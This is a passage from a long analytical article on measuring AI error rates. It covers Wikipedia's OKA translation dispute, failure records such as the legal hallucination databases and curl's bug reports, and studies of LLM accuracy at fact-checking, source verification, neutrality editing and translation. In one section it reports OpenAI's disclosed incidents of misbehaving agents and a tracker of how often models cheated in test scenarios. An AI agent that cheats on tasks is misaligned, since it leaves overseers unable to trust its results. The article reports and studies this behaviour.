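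Five articles are too few for a precise estimate. If they were a random sample, finding one with a serious fault would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The sample wasn't quite random, because all the titles begin with numbers and most of the subjects are historical. Still, if only 1% of OKA's translations had such a serious fault, the chance of finding at least one in five articles would be about 5%. The spot check is therefore moderate evidence that serious faults are more common than the complaints suggest.

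Konieczny noted that the election article was by the same translator whose work had started the dispute, and saw this as evidence of a single "bad egg". Zimmerman thought that two translators had caused many of the problems. If so, the average for OKA could be a poor guide to the work of any one translator. But the election article still belongs in the count, because Lebleu didn't select it based on who translated it, and readers of the encyclopedia don't know who translated each article.

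A second spot check showed that checkers make mistakes too. A volunteer who didn't speak Polish used machine translation to check an article about Walecznych Street and found four apparent changes of meaning. The translator agreed that architects had designed one building rather than built it, and that "rounded windows" was wrong. The translator also offered to reword a confusing comparison between two villas. The fourth suspected error, "glazed staircase", was defensible English for a staircase with large windows, and the volunteer had matched the windows to the wrong house number. An auditor who accepted the volunteer's list would have counted four errors instead of two or three.

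### The restrictions and OKA's reply

English Wikipedia restricted OKA's translators instead of banning OKA. Under the restrictions that 404 Media quotes, a translator who receives four correct warnings within six months about text that fails verification "will be blocked without further warning" if someone finds another example. Editors may then delete that translator's work without checking each piece, unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. The original proposal also required translators to check everything they add against its source, and it exempted text written before the rules took effect.

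Some volunteers thought the proposal was too weak, and others didn't want to punish low-paid translators for poor management. Zimmerman mostly supported it but objected to checking every offline source, which he said would make translation effectively impossible. Konieczny agreed that translators should look for text the model had invented, but didn't think they should have to re-verify an article that another Wikipedia had already accepted.

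Zimmerman told 404 Media that the new rules largely matched OKA's existing policies, though he would have preferred standards that applied to everyone. By April, OKA had adopted a stricter rule that translators should not translate a sentence unless they had personally checked that its inline sources clearly supported it. It was also considering having translators review one another's work before publication. Zimmerman said that in the worst case, a translator had added new material, including a citation to an unrelated page. He concluded that the main risk comes when translators act as editors.

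OKA also told the two translators to stop creating articles until they had reviewed all their earlier ones, and to keep a detailed record of their progress. That record could be used to calculate an actual error rate for their work, but this would probably be higher than the rate for OKA as a whole, because OKA singled them out because of their known mistakes.

The four-warning rule has the same weakness as the count of complaints: it depends on volunteers noticing errors. At five articles a week, a translator would publish 130 in six months. If 26 of those (20%) failed verification, volunteers would have to catch nearly one in five of the faulty articles and issue a separate warning for each of the first four before the rule led to a block. One volunteer who supported the proposal doubted that anyone would check more translations than before.

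## Do other public records of AI failures have the same gap?

Most do. People have compiled lists of fake citations in court filings, worthless bug reports and misbehaving AI agents, but few of these lists include a count of the times the same systems worked. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of what they have learned applies to AI.

### Side-effect reports

The US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of suspected side effects from drug companies, health professionals and patients. These reports can reveal harms that trials miss. If a drug seriously harms one user in 20,000, a trial of 3,000 people has an 86% chance of including no such case. Among a million users, about 50 would be harmed, and a handful of reports could be enough to start an investigation.

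The FDA nevertheless warns that the reports "cannot be used to estimate the incidence" of side effects. Its database doesn't show how many people took a drug without trouble, and many people with side effects never report them. The number of reports also isn't a reliable count of side effects, because some reports are duplicates and others may describe problems the drug didn't cause.

Publicity can also change the number of reports, according to FDA slides about the database. In 2017, New Zealand's drug-funding agency switched about 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of adverse reactions. There were 6 a month before any news coverage, about 26 a month after newspapers interviewed unhappy patients, and 79 a month while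 television news covered the story. The average was 6 again in the month before the television coverage and the three months after it.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to a *nocebo effect*, in which people who expect a drug to harm them develop symptoms or blame the drug for symptoms they would have had anyway. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, went from fewer than one a month to 24. But some patients may have had side effects all along and learned from the news that they could report them. We can't distinguish between these explanations using the number of reports.

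This example has an approximate denominator, since we know how many patients switched. The 317 reports during the television coverage came from at most 0.7% of them. But that is only the rate of reporting, and MacKrill and colleagues cite earlier estimates that fewer than 10% of adverse reactions reach a national database.

Researchers call the effect of publicity on reports *notoriety bias*. According to *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, media attention can stimulate reports of events that people already associate with a drug, even if those events haven't become more common. It can also distort comparisons between drugs. In 2017, a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox received wide coverage in France. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites a review of 1,544 patient reports from Nice that year, of which 1,372 (89%) concerned Levothyrox. That percentage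 is not a reliable estimate of the drug's share of side effects in Nice.

News stories about AI failures can have a similar effect on the records, because a judge who has read about fake citations has a reason to look for them.

### Fake citations in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of court cases involving AI fabrications in April 2025 to find out whether they were a real problem. He had identified 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin thinks there aren't that many, "all things considered".

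Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin explains that it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. A fake citation usually gets in only if the person filing it misses it, somebody else catches it and the court discusses it in a decision. The missing denominator is the number of filings that people prepared with AI, including those with sound citations.

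The number of recorded failures also depends on who compiles the record. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) compares Charlotin's US figures from early June 2026 with the number of cases that two legal research services, Lexis and Westlaw, flagged for suspected AI citations.

| Record | Federal cases | State or territorial cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
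| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three records list fairly similar numbers of federal cases, but Charlotin lists more than twice as many state cases as Westlaw. Some of the difference may come from different definitions. The law librarian who compared them found it "somewhat chilling" that all three miss anyone who was never caught.

These records also can't show which group makes mistakes most often. About 60% of Charlotin's US cases involve people representing themselves. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the United Kingdom, puts 64 of its 100 entries in that category and 18 under lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, warns that the figures do not establish how the groups' error rates compare. The split also depends on how many AI-assisted filings each group makes.

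Using too broad a denominator can be as misleading as having none. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, a blog post from the legal software company Clio, compares the known US cases with roughly 200 million court filings. Dividing Charlotin's 1,058 cases by that number gives about one in 190,000. Clio notes that the count includes only fabrications somebody caught and that most of the filings may not have involved AI. If, for example, people used AI for 1% of the filings and courts caught one in 50 of the faulty ones, 2.6% of AI-assisted filings would be faulty, which is 5,000 times the original figure.

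An experiment can measure how often models fabricate citations, though not how often court filings contain fabricated ones. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT. They then looked up every case citation the models produced, more than 8,000 in total. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were fabricated, compared with 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o from 2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 from late 2025.

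Liu and colleagues counted a citation as fabricated only if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. They didn't count real cases that failed to support the argument, so the full error rate would be higher. But they modeled their prompts on filings that had already gotten people into trouble, so the prompts may be harder than ordinary legal tasks. They also measured raw output, before a lawyer could check it.

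New cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Robert reports that Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That could be right, but the results for GPT-5.1 show that newer models don't always fabricate less, and Liu and colleagues tested no models from 2026. Lawyers may also be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about every fake citation.

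Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds older cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database and go by decision date, the database now has 1,406 cases from before April 2026. On May 17 it had 1,455 in total, which would leave only 49 for the first half of a quarter that now has 435. Charlotin probably added many of the spring cases later, and he may add more autumn cases too.

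### Bug reports to curl

Programs around the world use the software project curl to transfer data, and its volunteer maintainers rely on outsiders to report security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, keeps a public list of worthless AI-written reports under the username bagder, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*. The list covers only reports to curl's "bug bounty", a program that paid people for finding flaws. It provides a numerator, the bad reports that Stenberg recognized as AI-written, but no denominator, which would be all the reports that people wrote with AI, including the good ones.

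The curl project received some very good AI-assisted bug reports in September 2025. Stenberg's *A new breed of analyzers* (2025) explains that Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent a long list of possible problems that he had found mostly with an AI code analyzer. Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports* quotes Stenberg calling them "truly awesome findings". Stenberg had already made 22 fixes by then, and Willison counted 49 completed code changes that mentioned Rogers's data.

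Rogers told the Swedish electronics magazine etn.se that he could see the bugs in the code but hesitated to report them, in case he was wrong and ended up in the "hall of shame", curl's list of bad reports. Publicity about a drug's side effects brings in more reports of harm, but publicity about bad AI reports nearly kept at least one careful person from sending curl good ones. If others stayed silent for the same reason, AI reports looked worse than they would have otherwise.

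Curl ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, because it was receiving so many junk reports. But by April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and almost all of them involved AI. Of these reports, 15 to 16% identified a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before AI reports became common. Once nearly every report involves AI, the total number of reports closely approximates the number involving AI, which is the denominator that the list lacked.

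Better models may not be the only reason for the improvement, since ending the bounty also removed the reward for sending in guesses. But maintainers of more than 20 other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they had seen the same trend, so the end of curl's bounty is less likely to explain all of it.

A later batch of reports shows how much an error rate depends on the definition of an error. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed 5 as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and following the advice in the remaining one would have created the flaw it described. The scanner's error rate was therefore 89% if every finding that wasn't a vulnerability counts as an error, but 9% if only findings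 that identified no real problem count.

The maintainers had also raised their standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability, so they might have confirmed more than 5 of the same findings a year earlier. A drop in the confirmed share from 15 or 16% to 11% doesn't show that AI reports got worse.

Stenberg says that worthless AI reports have been "practically gone" since spring 2026, yet many curl users still believe the project is suffering from them. His list was a fair record of 2025, but it doesn't show how things have changed since.

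### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above search results. Soon after their US launch in May 2024, people shared screenshots of summaries that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. People shared what they found funny or alarming, and some of the screenshots were fake. Calculating an error rate would require counting the errors across all searches that produced a summary.

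Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, replied in a company blog post that month that Google had found content policy violations in fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with AI Overviews. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a summary can give the wrong year for a treaty without violating any content policy. Measuring accuracy would require checking every answer in a sample of real searches.

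Reid also noted that almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread. People who try to make a system fail will see a higher failure rate than people who use it normally, even if they report every result honestly.

### Judging Grokipedia by a few articles

The AI model Grok writes Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk launched in October 2025. Its articles form a known set, unlike the AI-assisted text on Wikipedia, so a researcher could check 400 at random and estimate the share with serious faults to within about 5 percentage points, whether the encyclopedia had ten thousand articles or a million.

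Well-known verdicts on Grokipedia rest on selected articles. The fact-checking site PolitiFact called Grokipedia error-prone when it had 885,279 articles. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, describes looking at articles on subjects such as science, music and economics but doesn't explain how PolitiFact picked them or how many had no problems. PolitiFact did find real errors. For example, the article on the singer Feist said her father died in May 2021 and cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian rock songs as its source. But PolitiFact later corrected its story because it had wrongly accused Grokipedia of an error about the Nobel Prize ceremony.

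In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, PolitiFact founder Bill Adair (2026) checked Grokipedia's two articles about himself, the subject he knew best. One had merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name. The other, about 5,600 words long, had 32 errors by his count, while Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had none. Length explains only part of the difference, because at the Grokipedia article's rate of one error per 175 words, the Wikipedia article would have had four.

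Adair could spot errors that an outside checker would miss, and a person's own biography is a more neutral choice than an article already known to be bad. If a thousand people each checked their own entries and published what they found, the results would be informative. But an entry that wrongly describes a journalist as a baseball manager makes a good story, while people whose entries are accurate have little reason to write about them.

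A random sample of whole articles would still not measure how reliable Grok's writing is, because Grokipedia copied much of its text from Wikipedia. Tuquero found that its article on "Monday" was a 96% match. Suppose that 80% of Grokipedia's claims come from Wikipedia and 5% of those are wrong, while 25% of the claims Grok added are wrong. The error rate for the whole encyclopedia would be 9%. A reader deciding whether to trust Grokipedia needs that figure, but a study of Grok would have to sample the added claims separately.

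### Scans of academic papers

Some records include sound output as well as failures from the start. In January 2026, GPTZero, which makes an AI detector of the same name, scanned all 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. TechCrunch reported that it had confirmed 100 non-existent references in 51 papers. At least 1.05% of the papers therefore contained a non-existent reference, though the rate per reference was much lower, since a paper typically has dozens.

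A full denominator doesn't help if errors are counted badly. H. Kemal İlter first reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led nowhere. Ten months later, the corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), reported that only 13 of 9,012 references, or 0.14%, were fabricated.

The first version extracted the references from PDF files. It often picked up stray text along with a valid identifier, which made real papers look untraceable, and it extracted no citations at all from 16 of the 50 papers. For the correction, İlter read the references from the papers' source files, searched again for the doubtful ones and then judged each of those individually. None of the 939 citations in the original count was fabricated. Of the 13 citations that were fabricated, nine were in papers that the first version had failed to read.

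The fabrications were also hard to catch automatically. Nine of them combined parts of real publications. One gave the correct identifier for a well-known paper on models refining their own answers, but invented the authors and altered the title. A program that checked only the identifier would have accepted it. İlter's automated search initially classed 8 of the 13 as partial matches to real works, not as missing. GPTZero may have missed similar references, which is another reason to treat its 1.1% as a minimum.

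In İlter's sample, 13 references were fabricated, or 0.14% of the total. They appeared in four of the 50 papers (8%), and two of those papers contained 11 of them.

Both scans measure how often a reader of these papers will come across a fake reference. They don't measure how often language models invent references, because the denominators include references that people found and typed in themselves, and authors may have removed some fabrications before publication.

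### AI-written Community Notes

Community Notes are short corrections that users of the social network X attach to misleading posts. X began letting AI programs write them in 2025. Volunteers rate each proposed note, and X displays it only if raters who have often disagreed both find it helpful. X also publishes data on the notes it never displays, so researchers can calculate what share of AI-written notes are displayed and compare it with the share for human-written notes.

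This record includes both failures and successes, which is close to what cleanup volunteers on Wikipedia lack. But raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is accurate. Many notes also never get enough agreement for a verdict, and counting them all as failures would give a much higher failure rate than leaving them out.

A fair comparison would also need AI and human notes on the same posts. If AI programs mostly handled easy cases, such as old photos with false captions, they could succeed more often than people without being better at writing notes.

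### Incidents and rates for AI agents

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, had misbehaved. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The list doesn't include the number of tasks the agents completed without trouble.

In December, the security startup Gray Swan published rates instead. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) shows how often agents cheated across 25 test scenarios:

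| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Someone who knew only about the 19 cases might have expected OpenAI's model to do badly, but it cheated least. The two records are compatible because most of the cases predate the tested model, and some involve behavior other than cheating. A company that investigates and discloses its failures will also have a longer list than one that doesn't.

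Gray Swan's percentages apply to its own scenarios. Testers studying cheating have good reason to choose tasks that allow and encourage it, so the rate in everyday work could be far lower. The ranking of the models is more likely than the percentages to hold outside the tests, though it could also change if everyday tasks encourage cheating in different ways.

### A test built from failures

Even a benchmark with a fixed number of questions can select on failure. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. They built it from questions that some AI model had already gotten wrong. The five best of the 18 models they tested answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

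Kelly and colleagues counted right and wrong answers to every question, so the denominator is complete. But they chose questions that are hard for models, so an error rate of 2 to 4% on this exam probably overstates how often the best models fail at easy questions in general.

The effect of such selection depends on whether a model's failures are repeatable. Suppose a model answers 99% of 100,000 easy questions correctly, and a researcher builds an exam from the 1,000 it missed. The model will score zero on the exam if it always fails on the same questions, but about 99% if it fails at random, because it missed those 1,000 only by chance.

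A different model could score well on that exam simply because it has different weaknesses, so it's risky to compare it with the model that supplied the failures. Drawing on the mistakes of several models reduces this problem but doesn't remove it if some of them supplied more questions than others.

Kelly and colleagues had a good reason to choose questions this way. They argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide its failures on simple things. A random sample of easy questions would contain few that the best models get wrong, so researchers would learn little from it about why those models fail. On this exam, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. Developers can use these results to decide what to fix.

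## How accurate are language models at particular editing tasks?

No single figure can describe how accurate language models are at editing, because a model can be good at finding errors in an article and bad at rewriting it. Even one task needs at least two figures. When a model checks for errors, its *precision* is the share of the errors it flags that are real, and its *recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of the real errors that it finds.

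Suppose an article contains 20 errors, and a model flags 10 passages as errors, 8 of them correctly. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. An editor who checks every flag before changing anything cares mostly about precision, because false alarms waste time. Someone who wants to declare the article free of errors needs high recall. A model could reach 100% recall by flagging every sentence, but its precision would be very low.

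### Finding factual errors

In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Tilman Bayer describes an experiment that measured precision but not recall. Each day for 31 days from early October 2025, Bayer gave ChatGPT, running GPT-5, the article featured on Wikipedia's main page. Featured articles have passed the site's strictest review and make up about 0.1% of the encyclopedia. The prompt was "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page", followed by a link.

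Bayer confirmed 38 of the 56 errors ChatGPT alleged, a precision of 68%. He rejected 13, could not settle 4 and judged that one did not apply. At least one allegation was correct in 28 of the 31 articles. For example, one article equated five miles with 10 kilometers, and another gave the wrong end date for a Confederate politician's term, an error that had been there for almost 13 years. Bayer considered most of the errors important but a few nitpicky, such as calling three of a cantata's six movements "most" of it.

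Some of the false alarms came from misreading the page or its sources. ChatGPT rejected a citation for the sales of the video game *Terraria* because the cited news story was mainly about another game, but the story included the *Terraria* figure. It also reported text as missing when readers could see it.

Bayer chose the articles by date, so his selection didn't depend on how ChatGPT performed on them. He also published every allegation with his verdict, so others can analyze the results. His table shows he confirmed 24 of the 31 allegations that ChatGPT listed first (77%), but only 14 of the 25 that followed (56%). Precision therefore probably depends on how many errors a user asks for.

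If the 56 allegations were independent, the 95% interval for precision would be roughly 55 to 79%. But allegations about the same article share a subject, sources and a page layout that ChatGPT may misread, so a second allegation about an article adds less information than one about a new article. In Bayer's table, three articles account for 6 of the 18 unconfirmed allegations. If verdicts within an article had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen to about 53 to 80%.

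The prompt also assumed that each article contained an error, so ChatGPT could not follow the instruction by answering that an article was fine. This encouraged it to report doubtful errors. A neutral question might have produced fewer claimed errors and higher precision.

Bayer was the only judge, and he knew that every allegation came from ChatGPT. Another editor, Wehwalt, disputed one of the confirmed errors, a statement that two British coins of the same size "could not co-exist". Both coins circulated for about ten years, but Wehwalt took the phrase to mean that the arrangement could not last. Without that error, the count falls to 27 articles out of 31. Wehwalt also argued that Bayer's correction introduced a doubt that wasn't in the source. If he is right, the experiment added an error to the article.

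Nobody knows how many errors ChatGPT missed, so if Bayer's verdicts are right, 90% is the minimum share of these articles that contained an error. Because that rate is per article, the share of claims that were wrong could be much smaller. If each article made 200 checkable claims, the 38 confirmed errors would affect about 0.6% of those claims. Commenters added that the main page features a more varied and more recently reviewed selection than featured articles as a whole, so the 90% may not apply to all featured articles.

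There is little other evidence on this task. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) notes that little research addresses factual errors by human writers, and tests models on artificial errors based on published corrections. It treats those corrections as representative of human errors, which is doubtful because a correction appears only after someone has noticed the mistake. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) describes AI agents as good at finding faults in decades-old papers. Measuring their precision would also require counting their false alarms.

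### Finding contradictions

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimated that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The researchers drew 700 short factual statements at random from a November 2024 copy. Their tool, CLAIRE, which uses a language model to search for conflicting passages elsewhere on the site, flagged 44 of the statements, and people confirmed 23.

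Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost (2025), reported the result under a headline about "at least 80 million inconsistent facts". The researchers' 99% interval runs from 1.6% to 5.0%, or 37.6 million to 121.9 million facts. "At least 38 million" would have been a safer claim, because 80 million is the middle of the interval and chance could have made it too high. The words "at least" are still fair in one respect, since CLAIRE may have missed contradictions.

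A contradiction rate differs from an error rate. Wikipedia's article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gave Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, while Costa's own article gave a birth date in 1902, which would make him 34, so at least one of the two must be wrong. But comparing articles for contradictions can't find a false statement about something that no other article mentions.

CLAIRE's precision on the random sample was 52% (23 out of 44). Semnani and colleagues also tested it on 478 other facts, 41% of which were contradictory, and it classified 69.3% of them correctly. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 69.6%. Together, the figures for these 478 facts imply a recall of about 86% and a precision of about 59%.

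They also imply that CLAIRE wrongly flagged about 42% of the consistent facts in the test. In the random sample, it wrongly flagged only about 3%. This is probably because the researchers built the test from facts for which a simpler program had already found seemingly conflicting evidence. The 69.3% is therefore a score on hard cases and would be a poor guide to how CLAIRE handles ordinary facts.

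The recall of 86% may be too high. People labeled the test facts with the help of evidence that CLAIRE had gathered, so they could have marked a fact as consistent because CLAIRE had missed the contradiction.

The CLAIRE tool seemed to help editors find contradictions. Eight experienced Wikipedians each spent half an hour looking for them with CLAIRE and half an hour without it, on different articles. They found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with CLAIRE, even though they could use search engines and chatbots in the other session. The researchers had chosen articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the gain on a typical article could be smaller.

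### Checking sources

In *AI Source Verification*, Alaexis describes a tool that Wikipedia editors can use to have a language model read an online source and judge whether it supports the claim in the article. As of March 2026, the tool caught about 70% of the citations that didn't support their claims and wrongly flagged fewer than 15% of the good ones. Alaexis warns that most of its flags are still false alarms, because few references are bad (roughly one in 20 to 50 in Alaexis's testing).

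The table shows what the same tool would do with 1,000 citations if it wrongly flagged 15% of the good ones:

| Share of citations that are bad | Bad citations flagged | Good citations flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14 | 147 | 9% |
| 5% | 35 | 143 | 20% |
| 30% | 210 | 105 | 67% |
| 45% | 315 | 83 | 79% |

The 45% figure is the rough minimum for cited sentences in Wiki Education's flagged articles. Volunteers could accurately describe the tool as very reliable if they use it on suspected AI text, or as a nuisance if they use it on ordinary articles.

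Walden and colleagues report that roughly 30% of claims in Wikipedia biographies are unsupported, in the published version of their study. This is far above Alaexis's 2 to 5%, probably in large part because Walden and colleagues counted every small claim that lacked support, while Alaexis counted genuine accuracy problems.

Some newer systems have much higher recall. *AtomCite* (2026) tests whether software can detect when a cited page in a long document doesn't support a claim. Two people judged the claims independently without seeing the software's verdicts. AtomCite caught 97.3 to 98.6% of the errors they found, and every error it missed was a claim that the page partly supported.

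A rival method caught over 99% of the bad claims but also flagged nearly half of the good ones. If 5% of 1,000 claims were bad, it would flag about 500 claims, and only about 50 of those would be bad. The rival scored better than AtomCite against automatically generated labels because many of its false alarms matched mistakes in the labels. When people checked the claims, AtomCite did better.

### Judging and restoring neutrality

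*Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could apply Wikipedia's neutrality policy. The test used passages that editors had flagged as biased between 2004 and 2019, along with the editors' neutral rewrites. Half of the passages were biased, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64% of the time.

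The models were GPT-3.5, Mistral-Medium and a January 2024 version of GPT-4, so the result describes AI from almost three years ago. They also made different kinds of errors. Without examples, GPT-3.5 labeled 83% of the passages biased, while Mistral-Medium too often labeled biased passages neutral.

Across all prompts, the models correctly flagged 63% of biased passages but also flagged 47% of neutral ones. If only 5% of the passages in a set were biased, precision would be about 7%, so a flagged passage would be only slightly more likely to be biased than one picked at random.

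These scores measure agreement with a particular Wikipedia editor. If a model calls an editor's rewrite biased, the model may be wrong, or the editor may have left some bias in the text. People find this judgment hard too. Ashkinaze and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people picked out the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time.

GPT-4 did better when the researchers asked it to fix biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, a form of recall. But it also changed much that the editors had left alone, often adding words or altering grammar despite instructions to make minimal changes. Its precision was therefore low when judged against the editors' versions.

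Paid online raters who didn't know who had written each version judged GPT-4's more neutral than the editor's 70% of the time and more fluent 61% of the time. Whether GPT-4 was good at the task depends on who is judging. A reader may like a smoother paragraph, but a Wikipedia editor has to check each added phrase for claims that aren't in the source.

### Translation and post-editing

In *AI Post-Editing in Production*, Nunziatini and Speroni (2026) tested a system that uses a language model for *post-editing*, which means correcting machine translations. Both work for Welocalize, the translation company that developed the system, so they had an interest in the result. But they had 60 professional translators judge the output without knowing which system had produced it.

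The translators assessed 6,618 segments of commercial text, translated from English into ten languages. They ranked five versions of each segment, with ties allowed:

| System | Ranked best | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, then AI post-editing | 57% | 15.8% |
| Mixed starting translations, then AI post-editing | 47% | 19.1% |
| Google Translate | 44% | 20.4% |
| Direct translation by a language model | 41% | 21.1% |
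| DeepL | 38% | 23.6% |

The last column gives shares of the errors made by all five systems, not error rates. The study also gives the number of major and critical errors per segment, which for the best system ranged from 0.06 in marketing text to 0.22 in text about medical devices.

The segments in the full dataset averaged fewer than eight words, so at the same error density, a 1,000-word text would contain about 8 severe errors if it were marketing and 28 if it were about medical devices. The study didn't include encyclopedia articles, which might have more or fewer errors. It also has no human baseline, because the translators didn't rank a human translation alongside the five systems.

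The comparison also favored Welocalize's system by giving it access to style guides and earlier human translations, which Google Translate and DeepL did not have. Nunziatini and Speroni say they did this deliberately because it reflects how companies work. The results therefore show how well the whole process worked, not how well each model translates.

The quality of the starting translation mattered too. In the mixed version, 19% of segments began with a partial match from a database of old translations, but those segments accounted for 33% of the severe errors. The mixed version scored slightly higher on automatic measures than the version that started from Google Translate, but the human judges preferred the Google Translate version. OKA's evaluation can't be compared with this study because OKA counted the changes its translators made to drafts.

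### Changing a text without damaging it

A copyeditor must leave correct content alone. 404 Media quotes a spreadsheet of copyediting instructions for OKA's translators, who were to paste an article's introduction into Gemini or ChatGPT and accept only changes that improved readability without altering the meaning. A model that improved ten sentences but changed one date would fail that standard, though a reader might notice only the improvements.

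*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this kind of damage with pairs of opposite instructions. In one pair, a model is asked to split an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then to merge the files again. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference in content is an error. This method doesn't require a person to judge each edit.

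They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including recipes, music notation and computer code:

| Model | Content preserved after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |

The figures after two edits are probably closer to what happens when someone asks for one change to a Wikipedia article. They still overstate the risk of light copyediting, because the tasks required reworking the whole document. The results after 20 edits are more relevant to an editor who repeatedly pastes a model's last version back in and asks for another improvement.

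The damage often came from rare but severe errors, which are easy to miss in a quick review. The models did best on Python code and worse on ordinary prose. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files and running code made the results slightly worse, although Laban and colleagues note that they did not use the best available agent software.

### Writing articles with citations

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI research agents, which search the web and write reports, to write articles on 100 subjects. Each subject already had a Wikipedia "Good Article", which is an article that has passed a volunteer's quality review. A language model then checked the agents' statements against the web pages they cited.

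The cited sources fully supported about 67% of statements from the two best systems, which used GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Only 3 to 4% contradicted the cited source, so most of the failures were statements that the checker couldn't confirm, some of which may have been sound. Wang and colleagues caution that paywalls and misplaced citations can lower the score, and that it isn't a definitive measure of how well the agents used their sources.

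The agents' 67% is close to the roughly 70% of claims that had support in the Wikipedia biographies Walden and colleagues studied. The two studies used different subjects, checkers and definitions of a claim, so they don't show that the agents were nearly as good as human editors. Still, given the Wikipedia figure, a third of statements failing a strict automated check is weak evidence that AI is unusually bad at sourcing.

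The agents did much worse on completeness. None covered more than 31% of the facts in the Wikipedia articles. An agent's article could therefore contain few false statements and still leave out most of what a reader needed.

The error rate here also depends on whether one counts whole responses or individual statements. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes an earlier study by Wu and colleagues in which sources did not fully support 50 to 90% of responses from seven models. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support.

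*LLMpedia* (2026) separates false claims from those that its checkers could not verify. It compares Grokipedia with LLMpedia, the researchers' own AI-written encyclopedia, on the subjects of the 1,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles. When checked against Wikipedia, the claims divided as follows:

| | True | False | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMpedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Grokipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |

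Grokipedia's error rate is about 21% if unverifiable claims count as errors and about 2% if they don't. This sample of the most-edited subjects is better evidence than a journalist's selection of bad articles, but these subjects are probably also among the best documented, so the rates for obscure subjects could be higher. Grokipedia's articles were also more than three times as long as LLMpedia's. If both encyclopedias make the same number of claims per word, an average Grokipedia article contains about eight times as many false claims as an LLMpedia one.

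Changing the evidence used to check claims can even change which model looks best. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) checks the same AI-written claims about people against web searches and then against Wikipedia. For methods that produced long answers, the share of supported claims was about 20 percentage points lower with Wikipedia. Two methods for making a model more factual seemed to make it worse when its claims were checked against the web, but better when they were checked against Wikipedia.

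### How old the tested models are

Most of these tests used models that their developers have since replaced:

| Task | Models tested | Date of the models or test |
|---|---|---|
| Judging neutrality | GPT-3.5, Mistral-Medium, GPT-4 | Early 2024 |
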